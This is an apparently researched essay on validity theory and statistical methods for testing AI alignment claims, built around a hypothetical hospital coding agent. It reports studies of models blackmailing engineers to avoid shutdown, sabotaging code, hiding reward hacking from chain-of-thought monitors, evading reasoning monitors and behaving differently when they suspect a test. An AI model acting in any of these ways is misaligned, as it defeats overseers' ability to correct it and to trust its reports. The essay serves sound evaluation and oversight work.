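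The distinction Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden draw between truth and evidence is useful for AI. Apollo's inconclusive test of Opus 4.6 left the evaluators without evidence but did not change what was true of the model. But Borsboom and his colleagues base their idea of truth on a minimal definition. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), they call a test valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Shepard asks what happens when there are several causes, for example when both intelligence and earlier practice on similar questions raise a score. Borsboom and his colleagues accept that a test can be valid in their sense and also biased. An honesty test could therefore meet the definition and still mislead people if its results depended on both the model's honesty and its suspicion of being tested.

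Cizek concedes that values enter science at every stage, and Cizek's argument doesn't require otherwise. The best reply on Cizek's behalf is that a value judgment can set a standard without determining who meets it. Officials make a value judgment when they set a poverty line, but the number of households below it is then a matter of fact. Evaluators can treat alignment the same way by stating the standard next to the result. Both assessors of the leaking model could report that "the model sent confidential material outside the organisation without permission in 2% of these cases", whatever they think of leaking.

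### The argument from inductive risk

Stating the standard doesn't remove values altogether, because someone still has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Inductive risk is the risk of harm from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument about it in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953):

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
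2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
5. Deciding how serious a mistake would be is a value judgment, so scientists make value judgments in their role as scientists.

Rudner contrasted a drug that may contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that may be defective. Anyone would want much stronger evidence before accepting that the drug is safe than before accepting that the buckles are sound.

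A little arithmetic turns the fourth step into a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, given the evidence. Someone who accepts the claim is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and someone who rejects it is wrong with probability *p*. Accepting therefore has the lower expected cost when

*(1 − p) × cost of wrongly accepting < p × cost of wrongly rejecting*

which rearranges to

*p > cost of wrongly accepting ÷ (cost of wrongly accepting + cost of wrongly rejecting)*

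If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If wrongly accepting is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting, the threshold is 99 ÷ (99 + 1), or 0.99. The formula assumes that correct decisions cause no loss and that somebody can measure both mistakes on one scale, which is often the hardest part.

Suppose the evidence gives a probability of 0.97 that the coding agent reports at least 98% of its failures on the hospital's kind of task. If the agent works on a copy of the billing system and an engineer checks its changes, wrongly relying on its reports might do nine times as much harm as wrongly distrusting them. The threshold for accepting the claim is then 0.90, so the company can accept it. If the agent directly controls the live system, the ratio might be 99 to 1, which would raise the threshold to 0.99, and the company couldn't accept the same claim on the same evidence.

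The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey thought that examples like this refuted Rudner's first step. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he argued that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave acceptance to the people who have to act. In Jeffrey's example, the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus does not specify whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so no single threshold could suit both. On this view, the agent's evaluators should report only the 0.97, and each customer should apply its own threshold.

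Rudner anticipated this kind of reply in his 1953 paper. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.97 has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.97, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. The logic is open to doubt, because being 97% confident of something is different from accepting a statement about one's confidence. A bettor, for example, can offer odds on a horse without holding any theory about the odds. But a published probability also depends on which tasks the evaluators chose, how many they ran and when they stopped, and each choice required deciding that the evidence was good enough to proceed.

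The philosopher Heather Douglas developed this argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver counted different numbers of tumours. Counting borderline tissue as cancerous makes a study more likely to overstate the danger and lead to needless regulation, while counting it as harmless raises the risk that the study understates the danger and leaves people exposed. Pathologists have to make this choice before anyone can calculate a probability, so it affects whatever probability the scientists later report.

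People who grade a model's transcripts face the same choice. Suppose the coding agent fails 1,000 times. It reports 960 failures plainly, conceals 15, and writes something vague about the other 25, such as "some checks may need attention". A strict grader, who doesn't count the vague reports, finds that the agent reported 96% of its failures. A lenient grader, who counts them, finds 98.5%. A claim that the agent reports at least 98% of its failures is therefore true only under the lenient grading.

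The evaluators can settle the rule for vague answers before they see any results, or they can publish both counts and let a hospital choose the one that suits its risks. This achieves much of what Jeffrey wanted, but not all of it, because an assessment may involve thousands of such choices and nobody can report each of them in two versions.

Even so, Douglas holds in a later book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), that values may influence how much evidence a scientist demands but may not substitute for evidence. A company's desire to release its agent is therefore not a reason to believe that the agent reports its failures.

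### The decision as the last link in a chain

Michael Kane takes a middle position between one judgment and two. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane asks investigators to write out an "interpretation/use argument", listing every inference and assumption that leads from a person's answers to a conclusion and from there to a decision, and then to look for weak points. Kane uses "validation" for the whole argument, as Shepard and Sireci want. But Kane also accepts most of what Cizek wants, holding that rejecting a use does not necessarily invalidate the interpretation it rests on, and that validating the interpretation does not validate the use.

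Shepard describes an example from Kane (1992) in which a college uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial algebra course. The argument for using the test this way depends on the assumptions that calculus requires algebra, that the test represents the necessary skills and that the remedial course teaches them. A less obvious assumption is that students with high scores would not do better in calculus if they took the remedial course too. If they would, the college should send everyone to the remedial course, and the test would have no purpose even if every score were accurate.

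Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply Kane's approach to machine learning benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems on which researchers compare models. In the version they revised in August 2026, they describe five kinds of inference, each with its own conditions. One concerns the limits of what any model could predict. The other four fit the coding agent:

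| Inference | What it would mean for the coding agent | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The reporting rate in the test also holds for new tasks of the same kind | The agent trained on the test tasks, or there were too few of them |
| Extrapolation | The rate holds on other sets of tasks and other ways of scoring | The rate falls when failures are harder to notice |
| Conceptualisation | The tasks capture what people mean by honest reporting | The tasks cover broken code but not misleading summaries |
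| Decision | A hospital should give live access to any agent that reports at least 98% of its failures | An unreported failure does more harm than the rule allows for |

They take three conditions for the decision from Kane. The decision rule must reflect the benefits and costs of acting on it, treat different groups of people fairly, and have no harmful effects on the wider system compared with other rules. Examinations can harm the wider system by changing what schools teach, and a release gate can do so by tempting developers to train towards the test. None of these conditions appears in the earlier links, so the decision needs evidence that the score cannot provide.

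The chain also allows for accepting a smaller claim, an option missing from Rudner's choice between accepting and rejecting. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, using the original method, models scored 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet gives stronger support to claims about which model is better than to claims about how often a model errs. If an alignment assessment had the same limitation, the hospital could use it to choose between two agents, but not to decide whether either was good enough for live access.

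They also discuss a competition to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out, in which all 160 models did poorly. Concluding too quickly that such outcomes are unpredictable could deprive society of useful policies, while the opposite error could lead officials to trust bad predictions. They conclude only that accuracy is very likely to be low with the data typically available.

The last inference in Kane's chain justifies a rule for acting on scores, which for an AI developer is a release gate. But a decision to deploy a particular model may not start from an alignment score, as with the small message filter. Kane compares the inferences to spans of a bridge, where one failure can bring down the conclusion. A deployment that depends mainly on tight permissions and human checks can still be justified if an inference in the alignment argument fails, because its justification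 doesn't rely on that argument. Kane's method suits deployments that rely on an alignment claim, but investigators need an argument with a different starting point for the others.

### Separating questions, evidence and people

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three kinds of separation as one. A company can separate the questions, asking in different sentences how the model behaves and whether to deploy it. It can separate the evidence, so that each item counts towards only one question. Or it can separate the people, so that those who assess the model don't decide whether to deploy it.

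None of the objections is a good reason to merge the two questions. Shepard relies on the separation herself when she says an IQ test might measure intelligence well in one context and still be wrong for placing children in another. Her point about public misunderstanding also supports it, since the surest way to stop a customer from taking "aligned" to mean "fit for use" is to answer both questions explicitly. Rudner and Douglas show that values affect when people accept an answer about a model's behaviour, but the answer is still true or false.

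The separation of evidence holds only in part. Shepard is right that the intended use helps to decide which evidence of behaviour is relevant, and one result can bear on both questions. If the hospital's logs show that the agent hid a failure, that counts against both the claim about its reporting and its access to the live system. But Cizek is still right on the narrower point that the two bodies of evidence can't compensate for each other. If the agent saves the hospital a great deal of money, those savings are not evidence about whether it reports its failures.

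The objections most weaken the case for having different people make the two judgments. Jeffrey's division of labour, in which scientists supply probabilities and others decide, needs assessors whose numbers contain no value judgments, and so does the border that Borsboom and Wijsen draw between science and politics. Douglas's pathologists could not have avoided value judgments, and neither can someone grading vague transcripts. The people who test the agent need to know the consequences of a missed failure for the hospital, and the people who decide need to know how the graders treated the doubtful cases. Separate teams may still be worth having, because a team that wants to ship the agent has a motive to read vague answers generously. That argument is about incentives and would hold even if Cizek were wrong about validity.

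## Stating and testing the claim that a model behaves as described

The statement "the coding agent is aligned" is too vague to test. Before the hospital lets the agent change live bills, it needs to know how often the agent will delete or damage something that nobody asked it to touch. Evaluators could test this version:

*Version 3.2 of the coding agent, running with the hospital's prompts, tools and permissions, takes an unauthorised destructive action in at most 1 in 1,000 billing maintenance tasks (95% confidence).*

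The claim has six parts, and evaluators need to settle all of them before they see any results.

| Part | For the coding agent | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3.2, with no later fine-tuning | A retrained model may behave differently |
| Scaffold | The hospital's prompts, database tools and session memory, with write access to the billing system | The same model may act differently with other tools |
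| Kind of task | Changes to billing software like those staff requested over the past two years | Some tasks offer more chances to do damage than others |
| Behaviour | Deleting, overwriting or disabling data or services without permission from the request or a standing rule | Two graders should classify the same transcript in the same way |
| Maximum rate | 1 in 1,000 tasks | Without a number, no result could contradict the claim |
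| Confidence | 95% | A clean record over 20 tasks is much weaker evidence than one over 3,000 |

The definition of the behaviour needs the most care. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports Google's figures for Carbon, a model for software engineering. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Carbon's rate of successful cheating fell to 0%, while its rate of attempted cheating fell to 0.4%, or 1 run in 250. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, Carbon would pass if evaluators counted successes and fail if they counted attempts. The hospital should count attempts, because a permission setting that blocks a deletion during the test may not be present elsewhere.

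The unit of the rate also matters. An agent that handles 200 tasks a day and does something destructive in 1 of every 1,000 would do so about once every five days. A task that lasts all day also offers more chances for damage than one that lasts five minutes, so a per-task rate measured on short tasks may be too low for long ones.

### Model, scaffold and context

Varad Vishwarupe and colleagues at Oxford explain why the claim can't name the model alone. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, they write behaviour in use as a function of three things:

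*B = f(M, S, C)*

*M* is the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), *S* is the scaffold and *C* is the context, which includes the users, the field of work and the human oversight. The paper's example is two imagined medical advice systems built on one model. The first passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its answer. The second makes the model ask about medical history, other medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone can't distinguish the two systems, because the model is the same in both. Anyone who draws a conclusion about *B* from such a test has to hold *S* and *C* fixed or show that they make no difference.

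In an audit of how far existing tests cover the scaffold and context, two outside coders read the documentation for 16 benchmarks and scored each from 0 to 2 on eight aspects of interaction, such as whether it tests a model's handling of unclear requests or its memory of what a user said earlier. The coders agreed closely, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. None of the benchmarks measured whether a model helps users check its answers, and only one partly measured whether it lets users steer how it works.

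The audit also found that realistic data doesn't guarantee a realistic test. Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models, scored on four of the eight aspects. Arena-Hard, a set of prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, scored on only one. The audit describes what the benchmarks measure, not how well any model behaves. Its eight aspects come from research on how people work with computers, so a list that started from sabotage or deception would have exposed different gaps.

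An experiment with 180 transcripts tested the effect of the scaffold directly. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout) each answered 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under four sets of standing instructions. One set was a plain chatbot prompt. The other three told the model to clear up ambiguities first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its assumptions and uncertainty so that the user could check the answer. Two coders graded the transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had received.

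On the 12 prompts that left out important information, the instructions about checking raised Claude's score for helping users verify answers from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o scored 0.33 with all four sets of instructions. Llama scored highest with the plain prompt, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A developer who tested the instructions only on Claude and expected the same improvement from GPT-4o would have been badly wrong.

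This is good evidence that evaluators have to test a model and scaffold together, but weaker evidence about how large the problem is for a coding agent. The scaffolds differed only in their instructions, not in tools or memory, and the coders graded how helpful the answers were, not whether the model did damage. With 12 prompts per condition, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect on GPT-4o.

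A scaffold can improve a model's behaviour or make it worse, so a result from one scaffold sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on results from another. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that evidence from a lower level, such as the model alone, provides an "upper bound" for claims about the deployed system. If they mean that a model can't do better in deployment than in the test, their own experiment contradicts them, because Claude went from near the bottom of the scale to the top when given the right instructions.

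They sensibly propose replacing "model *M* is aligned" with "model *M* under scaffold *S* in deployment context *C* scores *X* on dimensions *D*", and letting developers write "not measured" wherever that is true. The claim about the coding agent follows this form and adds a maximum rate and a confidence level, which are necessary in a statement about rare damage.

### How many tasks the claim needs

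Suppose the evaluators run 3,000 tasks and the agent does nothing destructive in any of them. If *p* is the agent's true rate and the tasks are independent, the chance of a clean record over *n* tasks is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

An agent exactly at the limit, with *p* = 0.001, would have a clean record over 3,000 tasks with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, which is just under 0.05. A worse agent would be even less likely to manage it. After a clean record, the evaluators can therefore reject any rate above about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the upper bound for any number of clean tasks:

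*upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n*

| Tasks with no failures | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A reported rate of 0% means little without the number of tasks. Help Net Security doesn't give that number for Carbon's 0% cheating rate. If the benchmark involved 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

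The 95% means that an agent at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The 95% isn't the probability that the claim is true, which a decision-maker weighing the harms of the two possible mistakes would want. To get that probability, the evaluators would also need an estimate of how likely the claim was before the test.

A rule that allows no failures can also reject good agents. An agent that does damage once in 10,000 tasks fails at a tenth of the rate the claim allows, but it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 tasks. One failure raises the upper bound to about 0.16%. If the evaluators want to allow one failure, they should plan from the start to run about 4,750 tasks. Deciding to run more only after seeing a failure raises the chance that a bad agent passes.

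Repeated attempts cause the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a developer runs 14 separate batches of 3,000 tasks on an agent exactly at the limit and plans to publish only a clean one. The developer has about an even chance of getting at least one clean batch, so readers need to know how many batches the developer ran.

The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent, which is often the weakest assumption. The evaluators might have written 30 scenarios and run each 100 times. If the agent nearly always does the same thing in the same scenario, the 3,000 runs contain little more information than 30 tasks, and the upper bound is about 9.5%. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent tasks as

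*n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 3,000 runs to about 275 and raises the bound to 1.1%. A clean record makes this hard to correct, since there are no failures from which to estimate the correlation. It is safer to write more scenarios and run each one fewer times.

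*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* reports a pilot with 54 graded outputs from only 18 test items. The analysis grouped the outputs by item to allow for this, and the margins of error became very wide. For four of the six kinds of label, the results could no longer distinguish the AI grader from one that always gave the same answer.

### Whether the tasks cover the claim

Cizek's first source of evidence about the meaning of a score is the content of the test. For the coding agent, this means checking whether the 3,000 tasks represent the work the claim covers. The 0.1% bound applies only to tasks that the evaluators could have drawn by the same method.

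Suppose the 3,000 test tasks were all routine requests, such as fixing bugs and changing reports. None involved merging duplicate patient accounts, which makes up 5% of the agent's work at the hospital. If the agent destroys records in 1 merge out of 10, its overall failure rate is at least 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%. That is five times the limit, yet the tests would show no failures. Another 30,000 routine tasks would lower the bound on the failure rate for routine work to about 0.01% but provide no information about merges.

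*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) connects this problem with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for green things first examined before a certain date and blue things first examined later. Emeralds examined before the date are both green and grue, so they fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two statements predict different colors for emeralds first examined after the date. In the same way, the 3,000 clean tasks fit both "this agent doesn't destroy records" and "this agent doesn't destroy records during routine work". More routine tasks can't distinguish between these two statements, but a few hundred merges could.

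Reynolds lists several kinds of evidence that could justify extending a result to new cases. The most direct is to sample the new cases. Evaluators can also vary a feature they suspect matters, such as whether a backup exists, while keeping everything else the same. Background knowledge also helps them judge which features are likely to matter. For example, nobody expects the agent's behaviour to depend on a patient's surname, but it might well depend on whether a command can be undone.

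Test makers don't always choose tasks this carefully. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, writes that researchers often select data because it is available rather than representative. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities of concern under the European Union's AI Act. More than 60% of the relevant questions were about a model's tendency to make things up, and none were about evading human oversight, copying itself or developing AI on its own. The analysis covered public benchmarks, so developers' private tests may cover these capabilities better.

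A test of destructive behaviour also has to give the agent something to do. Caban describes an airline booking benchmark on which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. Such an agent would pass every task in the hospital's test, because it would never delete a file. The evaluators should report how many tasks the agent completed, and enough of the tasks should give it an opportunity and an apparent reason to do damage. For example, the disk might be full and deleting old invoices might be the quickest solution.

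Evaluators are also likely to test for the failures they already know about. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic published experiments in which models from several companies blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up by testing models as autonomous agents in new scenarios, and found four more kinds of failure that a test for blackmail alone would have missed, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

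The best plan is to use two sets of tasks and report them separately, because an average of the two results wouldn't describe either set. A random sample of the hospital's past requests, including the merges, tests the claimed rate. A second set of cases, chosen to be difficult, shows which conditions lead the agent to do damage. A 2% failure rate on the difficult cases wouldn't contradict the claim of 1 in 1,000, since such cases may be rare in ordinary work.

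### What reasoning and internal evidence add

Cizek's second source is evidence about how test-takers arrive at their answers. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators can read this text, called the chain of thought. If the agent left the old invoices alone in all 3,000 tasks, the reasoning may show why. The agent might have looked for permission and found none, it might never have noticed that it could delete them, or it might have noticed but held back because it thought somebody was watching. All three explanations fit the clean record, but the third gives the hospital much less reassurance about unsupervised work.

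Google's model Gemini 4 Argon provides an example of the third kind. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes the model reasoning that if it hijacked a compiler, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". It decided against the hijack. A grader who looked only at its actions would have recorded good behaviour, but the model's stated reason might not apply where no researcher could find out.

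Written reasoning is useful evidence only if it reflects what the model is doing, and training can weaken that connection. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage about this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. It looked for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

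During the run, the features of the model's solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Over the same period, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone watching only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving.

To estimate the combined effect roughly, suppose the model committed 1,000 hacks in an initial period and that number then grew by the same 26%. Unmentioned hacks would rise from 112 to about 459, roughly four times as many, while mentioned hacks would fall from 888 to about 801.

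Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model continued to mention hacking about as often as before. The comparison supports Google's explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. But the percentages come from one small run that didn't contribute to any released model, so they aren't measurements of Argon. They show what can happen when training acts directly on what a model writes in its reasoning.

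Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason. thezvi thinks reading a model's reasoning is becoming less reliable anyway, perhaps because of indirect pressure from other parts of training. When Argon has a motive to get past a monitor that reads its reasoning, it often can, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Cheng adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for measuring this ability didn't exist yet.

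An agent's written reasoning is stronger evidence against an alignment claim than for it. If the agent writes that it will delete the audit log before anyone notices, the evaluators have learned something important, even if the command fails. They learn less from reasoning that contains nothing alarming, and how much less depends on the agent's training, so they should ask the developer whether any part of that training rewarded or penalised the text of the reasoning.

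Researchers can also look for activity inside a model that corresponds to an intention or a belief, which could reveal something the model doesn't write down. But according to Freiesleben, the clearest successes so far involve narrow concepts, such as a particular landmark or addition, and results for complex psychological attributes remain fragmentary. Although evaluators may become able to detect an internal signal for "I am about to delete something", they will still have to depend mainly on behaviour to judge whether a model respects the limits of its authority.

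### Whether separate measures agree

If a test measures what its makers intend, its results should agree with other measures of the same thing. Such agreement is Cizek's third source of evidence. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when developers rely on a single measure.

Researchers at Anthropic wanted to reduce misbehaviour in fictional scenarios that tempted a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them on average. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted. The rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when they used responses that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, and to about 1% when they nearly tripled the amount of training.

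Training on cases like those in the original test worked very well on that test, but it didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, which covered a much wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making the model much better in general.

Training data that looked nothing like the test gave a better result. It consisted of conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer. Training on only 3 million tokens (fragments of text) of these conversations reduced misbehaviour on the original test as much as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, which had about 28 times as many tokens. The model also did better on the broader audit.

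The same pattern appeared in models that Anthropic released. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling the test and almost never committed blackmail. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on scenarios like the test.

The 1% result was still accurate for scenarios like those in the test, but the conclusion that the model had become better behaved in general lacked support. A developer could have discovered this by comparing the two measures, but not by repeating the first.

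The hospital's evaluators could likewise ask a second team to look for destructive behaviour with its own scenarios and graders. If the agent has a clean record on the main test but the second team finds frequent damage, the evaluators should suspect that the main test is too narrow or that the agent has trained on something like it. Agreement between the two tests is useful only if they are independent. Reynolds points out that studies that share data or use related models may appear to support each other when they only repeat the same error. For example, two tests that use the same AI grader could miss the same deletions.

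Freiesleben would go further and have researchers write down the expected relationships before they build a test. Psychologists call such a map a nomological network. For the coding agent, the evaluators might predict that agents which delete files without permission also tend to give themselves extra access, and that the results have little to do with programming skill. If weaker agents do less damage only because they can't work out the right command, the test is partly measuring incompetence, and a more capable version may be more dangerous.

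### Contamination and unreliable judges

Even well-chosen tasks can give misleading results if the test is badly run, a problem covered by Cizek's fourth source of evidence. The most familiar problem is contamination, where a model has seen the test during training. Kutasov and colleagues avoided one form of it by experimenting on models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* cites research that replaced public test sets with new, independently built ones and found that the public scores had overstated performance. The hospital's 3,000 tasks should therefore stay private, including from the people who train the agent.

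If a test uses an AI model to play a person, such as a hospital clerk, the choice of model may also distort the results. Caban cites a study of customer service tasks in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

Somebody also has to grade 3,000 long transcripts, and developers usually give this work to another AI model. Rare behaviour makes such a judge hard to check. Suppose 3 of the 3,000 transcripts contain a destructive action, and the judge calls every transcript harmless. It agrees with a careful human on 99.9% of them and misses everything that matters. Statisticians therefore correct for the agreement that would occur by chance:

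*corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

For this judge, the chance agreement is also 99.9%, so the corrected figure is 0. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation, and 26 of them reported no statistic of this kind. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so this proportion isn't an estimate for the whole field, but the papers do include prominent work.

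Caban proposes a minimum corrected agreement of 0.80 when a score helps decide whether to deploy a model. This would exclude the judge that calls everything harmless, but it isn't strict enough when damage is rare. A judge that misses one of the three destructive actions and raises no false alarms still has a corrected agreement of about 0.80.

AI judges do make this kind of mistake. In the pilot for *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, a judge agreed with the author's labels between 66.7% and 98.1% of the time, depending on the kind of label. But it agreed on none of the outputs the author marked as risky, even though it could see the expected behaviour for each item. The pilot shows that high overall agreement can hide such failures, but it was tiny and only one person assigned the labels, so it doesn't establish how common they are.

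The same work cites an experiment on whether judges follow the definitions researchers give them. When the researchers changed the definition of "safe", the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed only about 5%. So if the hospital puts its own rules about who can authorise a deletion in the prompt, it can't assume that a judge will apply them.

The evaluators can measure how often a judge misses destructive actions by giving it transcripts that they know contain them. Suppose it catches 160 out of 200, or 80%. A clean record over 3,000 tasks then supports an upper bound of about 0.1% ÷ 0.8, or 0.125%, which is slightly too high to support the claim of 1 in 1,000. The evaluators would need about 3,750 clean tasks to support that claim, or they could claim 1 in 800 instead.

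False alarms are easier to handle. Google DeepMind researchers who used AI graders on 50,000 user prompts warned that many of the problems the graders flagged were probably not real. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of the hospital's transcripts would produce about 30 false alarms in 3,000 tasks, which a person could read in a few days. Evaluators can detect many destructive actions by comparing the database before and after each task, so that a human or an AI only has to judge whether the action was permitted.

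### When the agent suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is harder to correct, because it can change the behaviour evaluators are trying to measure. Suppose version 3.1 of the coding agent uses files or passwords from outside its test environment in 40% of scenarios, and version 3.2 does so in 3%.

The new version might stay within limits much better, or it might just recognise tests more often. If the possibility of a test appears in its reasoning more often than in version 3.1's, the two rates alone can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. If another version rarely identified tasks as possible tests but had the same 3% rate, that would be evidence that recognising tests doesn't explain the whole improvement.

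Frequent suspicion can also leave the evaluators with very little evidence. If the agent considers that it might be in a test during 96% of the 3,000 tasks, only 120 tasks show how it behaves when the idea doesn't occur to it, although considering the possibility isn't the same as believing it.

A clean record over those 120 tasks gives an upper bound of about 2.5%, or 25 times the claimed limit. This bound may be too low, because the agent might have suspected a test in some of the 120 without writing it down. Those tasks might also differ from the rest in other ways, perhaps by being shorter or simpler.

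The evaluators can't correct the result by assuming that a model always behaves better when it suspects a test. onexerxes, a newsletter, quotes researchers who found that Google's Gemini sometimes takes undesirable actions even after reasoning that a scenario is artificial, and that in some cases this reasoning made such actions more common. A model may reason that deleting the database is harmless because nothing in the scenario is real. thezvi likewise finds evidence that suspicion can both improve and worsen the behaviour of Gemini 4 Argon, which suspects tests much more often than Google's earlier models.

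Measuring the effect is better than guessing its direction. The evaluators could build tasks from the hospital's real past requests, then make some versions more artificial by adding obviously invented names or an implausibly convenient password. If the agent's suspicion differs between the realistic and artificial versions but it does equally little damage in both, the result is less likely to depend on suspicion. If the agent suspects a test in nearly every version, the comparison won't work. The evaluators could then claim only that the agent avoids destructive actions when it suspects a test, and a stronger claim would need evidence from its real work.

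## Justifying a particular deployment

Suppose the evaluators finish their 3,000 tasks without a failure and conclude that the coding agent takes an unauthorised destructive action in at most 1 in 1,000 billing tasks. To decide whether to use the agent, the hospital's managers also need to know how much harm a destructive action would do, how often somebody would catch it in time, how useful the agent's work is and what the hospital would do without the agent. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for estimating AI risk, defines risk as expected harm over a stated period, so risk can change with the conditions of use while the model stays the same.

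### Specifying the deployment

The question "Should the hospital deploy the agent?" is as vague as the claim "the agent is aligned". The managers have to settle seven things before they can answer it. The table gives all seven for two hypothetical deployments of the same agent.

| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Billing staff at one hospital | Billing staff at 100 hospitals that share a contractor |
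| Permissions | Edits a copy of the billing system | Edits the live systems |
| Volume | 10,000 tasks a month | 1,000,000 tasks a month |
| Safeguards | An engineer reviews every change and catches 90% of failures | Automatic checks catch 50% of failures |
| Reversibility | Staff can undo a change for a week after it goes live, so an uncaught failure costs $200 | Bills and insurance claims go out at once, so an uncaught failure costs $50,000 |
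| Duration | Three months, then a review | A two-year contract |
| Alternative | Staff keep doing the work | Staff keep doing the work |

A model's permissions can matter more than who uses it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages with different protections. According to IT之家's Chinese summary, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the risk rises when staff start using a model, because they can connect it to the wider internet, company messages, code and internal infrastructure. A developer therefore can't assume that internal use is low-risk.

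It matters whether the release can be reversed, as well as whether each action can. A hospital can withdraw the agent's password in a minute, but a developer who publishes a model's weights can't get them back, and other people can retrain the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that retraining can weaken a model's safety protections, so an estimate of harm made on the day of release may soon be too low.

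### Evidence about the use

Cizek's four sources of evidence for test use (consequences, costs, alternatives and fairness) also apply to deploying a model, with little change.

Consequences include the benefits, the severity of any harm, and who receives each. A pilot (a small trial on real work) provides good evidence of benefits because every task adds information. After 500 tasks, the hospital would have a fair idea of how much staff time the agent saves. The same pilot would provide poor evidence about rare harm. If the agent fails on 1 in 1,000 tasks, there is a 61% chance that a pilot of 500 tasks would include no failures.

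To estimate how severe an error would be, the hospital can look at its records of what past billing errors cost to correct. Those records will probably leave out harm to other people. A wrong bill may take a clerk an hour to fix, but the patient who received it may have missed a rent payment or heard from a debt collector.

The managers also need evidence that the safeguards work. The simplest test is to plant errors in the engineer's queue. If the engineer catches 90 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between about 82% and 95%. The planted errors should resemble the agent's own failures, which may look more plausible than mistakes a tester invents quickly. The engineer shouldn't know when the test is happening.

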